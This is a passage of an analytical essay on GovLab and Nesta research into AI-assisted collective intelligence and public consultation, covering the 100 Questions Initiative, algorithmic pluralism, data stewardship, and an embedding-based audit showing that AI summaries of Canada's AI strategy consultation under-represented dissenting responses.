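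Nesta, a British innovation foundation, set out five types while preparing its 2020 report, *The future of minds and machines*. It sorted projects by how people and machines share the work:

- People and machines take turns on a problem.
- Machines work on data that crowds or sensors supply.
- People and machines work on the same task at the same time.
- Machines match people with information, tasks or one another.
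- Groups of people audit AI or help to build better AI.

The passport consultation fits Nesta's first type, since people answered, software grouped the answers and people checked the groups. Camden fits the second. The fifth type covers Human-Driven Artificial Intelligence, which has no place in GovLab's scheme. One of Nesta's examples is Mozilla's Common Voice, in which volunteers record and check speech so that developers can train software on a wider range of voices. An official who knows what she wants to achieve would probably find GovLab's classes easier to use, but Nesta's types show more clearly who could catch a machine's mistakes.

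### Findings and advice

Verhulst and colleagues concluded that the field was still "nascent". Insights.US and Assembl used AI mostly to mine and group text, and people then had to work out what the groups meant. Organisers rarely set measures of success or formally assessed what their intended participants needed. Projects often had trouble attracting people and making the results useful.

The researchers also found that very little work had been done on Human-Driven Artificial Intelligence. That may be true, but their search was a poor test of it because they were looking for tools that help governments understand citizens, which mainly fall under Augmented Collective Intelligence. A search for projects in which the public examines algorithms might have found more.

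Their advice to institutions has five steps:

1. Decide whose needs the project is meant to reveal.
2. Work out how to reach those people.
3. Collect their contributions, either by asking a question or from their ordinary activity.
4. Analyse the material by rules and measures agreed in advance.
5. Use the results to make policy or to plan further research, and publish them where privacy allows.

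Most of this advice is sensible regardless of the evidence. In Paris, talking to a few civil servants beforehand might have revealed that they would be afraid to speak for their employers. The advice to seek partners in other sectors has less support. Partners helped the State Department find respondents, but Carrot went bankrupt despite backing from governments, health charities and loyalty companies.

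Five hand-picked cases can show that a project is feasible and how it can go wrong, but not how often such projects succeed. They also can't show how much the AI contributed, because nobody ran the same project without it. The State Department could easily have tested this by giving the same thousand answers to officials without the software and comparing the insights they found and the hours they took. Nesta recommended in its 2020 report that teams name the baseline they will use to measure any improvement, and that they ask at the start and again at the end whether the project really needs AI, since some projects, possibly including the passport consultation, may well not.

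## GovLab's later writing on AI and public decisions

After 2019, people at GovLab developed the idea in two ways. Verhulst worked mainly on data and on who should decide which questions it should be used to answer. Beth Simone Noveck, GovLab's director, worked on how officials can use AI to consult the public and then act on what they learn.

### What institutions need

Nesta published *Using Collective Intelligence to Solve Public Problems*, a joint report with GovLab, in October 2020. Verhulst's colleagues, including GovLab senior fellow Matt Ryan, wrote it. To learn why so few collective intelligence projects last, they held three dozen interviews with public officials, platform creators and community managers, and studied 30 cases on six continents. They counted a project as successful if it met its goals, did so efficiently and survived a political change such as a new leader.

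They compared two contests in which the public proposed solutions to public problems. In Costa Rica, a nonprofit named IDEAS Labs asked for ideas in 13 broad areas and received 660. Only four of the winning ideas were policy changes, and the government adopted all four. IDEAS Labs ran out of money, however, and could not repeat the contest. The Mexican city of San Pedro Garza García set four well-defined problems, plus an open category, and received 125 applications. The winners, 50 people in all, then had ten weeks of coaching to turn their ideas into workable plans. The city began carrying out several of the plans and hired the contest's director to run its public engagement.

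The researchers credited the Mexican contest's success to its narrower scope, its training and the involvement of civil servants. This explanation is plausible, but GovLab helped run the contest, and the two projects differed in many other ways. The most striking result may also compare different groups of children. According to the mayor's office, the share of children in a pilot neighbourhood who went to school one child to a car fell from 85 per cent to less than 5 per cent in a year, but elsewhere the case study gives 85 per cent as the figure for the wider area. The participants were also a narrow group, since 94 per cent had a university degree.

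The report's ten lessons cover careful planning, open-source tools, training, money, staff and political support. Nearly all the successful public projects had at least one employee to run them. Athens has five full-time staff and one part-time for a network of nearly 450 community groups. In Taiwan, every ministry must appoint an officer to handle public participation.

AI has a small part in the report. Ushahidi, a Kenyan organisation whose software maps reports from the public during crises, built a tool called SwiftRiver to filter and sort reports when too many arrived at once. SwiftRiver was an example of what Verhulst named Augmented Collective Intelligence several years later. Ushahidi gave up on the tool in 2015 because it lacked the open-source software to develop the algorithms. Language models have since made such sorting easy, but a city still needs someone to read the results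 and someone with the authority to act on them.

### The 100 Questions Initiative

Verhulst's own project brings people in earlier, before anyone has chosen the data. GovLab launched the 100 Questions Initiative in May 2019 with money from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation. The aim, as Shaw and Verhulst (2020), in *Sourcing the 100 Questions that Matter*, explained, is to find 100 pressing questions that people could answer if they had responsible access to the right data. The process works like this:

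1. GovLab maps a field such as migration, gender or governance. The GovLab's *Improving Governance with Data* divides governance into transparency and accountability, efficiency and effectiveness, and inclusion and participation.
2. GovLab recruits "bilinguals", people who know both the field and data science. More than 134 took part in the governance round.
3. The bilinguals propose questions, favouring those with high potential impact, novelty and feasibility. They came up with 170 on governance, according to The Asia Foundation's *Towards a New Governance Agenda*.
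4. The bilinguals narrow the list to ten.
5. The public comments on the ten and votes on which three GovLab and its partners should pursue first.

The experts therefore have most of the power, and the public chooses among questions the experts have already picked. The number of votes can also be small. The leading migration question, on how to reduce polarisation and anti-immigrant feeling, had 118 votes when Devex published *A new experiment will direct data at crowdsourced gender questions*.

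In 2018 Verhulst had worried that a narrow community might end up running a collective project, but he deliberately assembled one for this initiative. He did so because the initiative can only use questions that some dataset can answer, and most people don't know what datasets exist. But someone who has been through the immigration system may know of a problem that no data scientist would think to ask about. She can vote for one of the ten questions only after they have been chosen, and hers may not be among them.

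In *Questions as a device for data responsibility*, Verhulst argued that choosing the question is part of using data responsibly, and that several groups should share the task. The dispute over COMPAS illustrates this, though the example isn't his. Before anyone calculated an error rate, a group that included defendants might have objected to treating a new arrest as a new crime.

Verhulst has since extended the argument to generative AI. In *Generative AI and the New Tabula Rasa*, he worried that people who can get a draft in seconds may lose the habit of working out what to ask. In *Beyond Answers Presented by AI*, he and Chafetz called for a "science of questions" that uses participation to decide which questions matter most.

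The initiative is still running. In November 2025 The GovLab published ten priority questions on women's health, drawn up with the Centre for European Policy Studies and more than 70 bilinguals. It described them as reflecting "a broad global consensus", a strong claim for a list that started with a group of that size. In March 2026 GovLab tried a more open format, a "Questions Lab" with Brooklyn Public Library on how the city's open data could better meet New Yorkers' needs.

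### Choosing among biased systems

Verhulst's approach to bias also changed. In 2018 he hoped that a varied group of people would notice hidden biases in an AI system. In *Steering Responsible AI*, Verhulst (2023) started instead from what the writer Nora Khan calls the "fallacy of neutrality", the mistaken belief that designers can make a system free of bias. He reasoned that if every system has some bias, people should at least be able to choose among several, an idea he called algorithmic pluralism.

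He took the idea from media policy. Governments have limited how much of the press one owner can control, and have funded public broadcasters, so that no single account of events dominates. His modern example was the social network Bluesky, where users can switch between feeds built by different developers. He also pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user's behaviour.

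Verhulst acknowledged that a platform might moderate less and tell unhappy users to pick another feed. Many users would never change the default, and others would choose whatever confirmed their opinions. He also recognized that a rule meant to spread power might concentrate it, because the largest companies could most easily afford to comply.

Pluralism works better for news feeds, which readers can switch, than for public decisions. A defendant cannot choose which risk score the judge sees, and a fire department can inspect buildings in only one order at a time. People have to make such decisions together, which again raises Verhulst's 2018 question of who gets a say.

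Local government is one place where people can choose together. In 2020, Verhulst and the sociologist Mona Sloane wrote about "AI localism", the governance of AI by cities and other local authorities. He cited that article in 2023 when arguing for algorithms that reflect different values. GovLab keeps a collection of local examples, and in September 2025 it highlighted five additions from places including Reykjavík and Manchester. The measures included staff guidelines graded by risk, rules for buying AI, and AI-assisted public deliberation.

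### Verhulst's 2026 essays on data

By 2026 Verhulst was writing mostly about data governance, the rules and practices that determine who may collect, share and reuse data. Many of his essays appear on Data Stewards, a website for people who manage data sharing. In *Data Governance in the AI Era* (April 2026) he objected that discussions of AI governance focus on models and their outputs, although a system is only as reliable as its data. Two days later, in *AI Summer, Data Winter*, he contrasted the boom in AI with shrinking access to data, which GovLab calls a "data winter".

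Verhulst was already worried about poor data in 2018, but at that time he wanted groups of people to find the errors and biases. In *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship* (January 2026), he proposed that institutions make data stewardship a separate function, so that someone is responsible for getting data reused safely.

In 2025 Verhulst and three co-authors published a report on "social licensing", or ways for communities to have a say in how AI systems reuse their data. Social licensing is similar to Human-Driven Artificial Intelligence, except that people set conditions on the data before anyone builds a system with it. Such a process would have suited Camden's Resident Index.

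### Noveck's work on public engagement

Noveck's work stays closer to Augmented Collective Intelligence. In *Doing Democracy with AI*, a February 2026 essay on the website Reboot Democracy, she and GovLab researcher Dane Gambrell argued that leaders increasingly believe in public engagement but don't know how to do it well. Noveck and Gambrell think engagement can start to affect decisions once institutions learn to design it properly.

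The essay introduced a free course from GovLab, the training organisation InnovateUS and Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. The course draws on 42 examples from 20 countries. InnovateUS's *Designing Democratic Engagement with AI* begins with the reasons for engagement, a planning checklist and guidance on setting goals. In June 2026 GovLab added an AI coach that asks officials about the consultation they are planning. Verhulst had imagined AI recruiting participants and sorting their contributions, whereas the coach helps officials decide what to ask for.

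InnovateUS has trained more than 250,000 public workers in AI and other skills, and workers reported in its surveys that they felt more knowledgeable and confident afterwards. GovLab acknowledged in October 2026 that it does not yet know whether the training leads to better services.

Noveck, in *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help* (June 2026), wrote that the challenge is "no longer getting people to speak" but building institutions that can listen. GovLab's cases from 2019 suggest otherwise, since the projects in Paris and Washington drew few people. A city can still reach many residents, but it takes work. Planners in Warren County, Kentucky, recently heard from nearly 8,000 residents and used AI tools to turn their views into a 25-year plan for the city of Bowling Green.

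Noveck does not want AI to replace public participation. In June 2026 she and José Martí criticised Habermolt, an experimental project in which AI agents deliberate and vote on people's behalf. They argued that representing someone takes more than predicting their preferences, and that people learn to govern themselves by participating. Their argument fits Verhulst's 2018 view of AI as a tool, even though the technology can now do much more.

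### A question tree in Argentina

In February 2026, Reboot Democracy published an example of AI-assisted planning at Red de Innovación Local (RIL), a nonprofit network that connects more than 10,000 public servants in 800 cities. RIL wanted to improve how municipalities plan, and its founder, Delfina Irazusta, expected the difficulty to be cultural rather than technical. Quaggiotto recounts in *Government Strategy Needs Reimagining* that Irazusta decided her own team should try the new process before recommending it to any city.

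The staff began with a "Questions Tree", a set of questions about the whole organisation, each team and each person's role. They combined the results in a shared document listing the main questions for RIL's strategy. The experiment also used PortalRIL, an AI platform trained on more than a decade of knowledge about local government. The software searched the teams' work for patterns, conflicting goals and ways the teams could help one another. Previously, each team's work plan had been largely separate.

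AI reportedly helped cut "months" of coordination to "weeks", but there is no count of hours or measure of whether the strategy was better. RIL also changed two things at once, so the time saved might have come from agreeing on the questions first rather than from the software. The participants were the network's own staff, so the exercise shows a promising way to run a planning meeting but doesn't test consulting residents.

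Quaggiotto connects the exercise to Verhulst's work by quoting his view that the most consequential failures of AI in policymaking often come from badly framed questions rather than poor models or data. This view is slightly at odds with Verhulst's April 2026 essay, which emphasizes data.

### Missing views in Canada's AI consultation

The strongest recent evidence against GovLab's optimism comes from Canada. In 2025 the government asked the public about its national AI strategy and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. It used several language models to classify the responses, had staff review the work at several stages, and published short summaries. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) tested how well two of these summaries, one on education and one on public trust, reflected what people had written.

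He used software that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. He then gave each person's response a coverage score:

c(i) = max_j cos(e_i, s_j)

Here e_i is the embedding of person i's response, s_j is the embedding of sentence j in the summary, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The score is therefore the response's similarity to the closest of the summary's six sentences. Mahajan called a person "excluded" if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

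By that definition, the summaries excluded 16.9 per cent of people on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. These totals mean little, because in any bell-shaped distribution about 16 per cent of values fall below that line. It is more informative to see whose responses fell below it. Mahajan sorted the responses into groups by similarity, and the rates varied enormously:

| Group of responses | Topic | People | Excluded |
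|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
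| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concluded that the summaries leave out dissent. The table mostly supports him, but the summaries covered almost all the sceptics of AI in education and missed half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation. The group labels are also rough, because a language model wrote each one from ten typical responses.

In April 2026 Mahajan also reported that both summaries did worse than six responses picked at random, but the result did not hold in a later version of the paper. That version compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length and found that the summaries had higher average coverage, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding software. Coverage was still lowest for criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight.

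The study can't show that AI caused the gaps, because it had no summary written entirely by people for comparison. An official limited to six sentences might also have left out the angriest responses. Geist (2026) noticed that the government's summary of its expert advisers' reports similarly left out most of their disagreements about how far and how fast to regulate AI.

GovLab's best reply is *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 blog post that accepts much of the objection. It argues that AI summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement and let readers trace each point to the evidence. It also argues that people should be able to contest summaries of their views, and that officials should connect the summaries to a real decision.

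These standards look at least partly achievable. In his later version, Mahajan used software to select passages from some of the submissions, keeping to the length of the official summaries. When tested against other submissions, the passages had better coverage than the official summaries, both on average and for the worst-covered responses. A ministry could publish such a selection beside its own summary, which would apply Verhulst's pluralism to consultations.

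### Consultation without power

In *What AI Can’t Do for Democracy*, Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, argues that politicians often ignore the public because they have no incentive to listen, and that better information, even a perfect summary of public input, won't give them one. A large AI-assisted consultation could even make matters worse by lending legitimacy to a decision that officials have already made. Berliner does think AI can help in some cases, depending on what officials want to learn. But some public input takes human attention and local knowledge to understand.

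Noveck agrees with much of this. She wrote that participation in Brazil became meaningful only when it was connected to decisions, and criticised consultations that serve as public relations. She proposes building the connection to decisions into the process from the start.

GovLab's best example is California's consultation after the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. Residents sent more than 1,300 comments, and AI helped turn them into 19 policy options, which residents then discussed and ranked. The state used the rankings to produce a five-part recovery plan. GovLab credits clear ownership of the work by state agencies, local governments and community groups, and support from the governor's office. The case is a good response to the criticism that consultations don't lead to action, but it also supports Berliner, because the state already wanted to act.

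When officials are reluctant to listen to the public, a legal duty to respond is more useful than better software. GovLab and Nesta described such a duty in their 2020 report. Since 2012, Finland's parliament has had to respond to, though not accept, any citizens' proposal that gathers 50,000 signatures within six months. By the time of the report, 37 proposals had done so.
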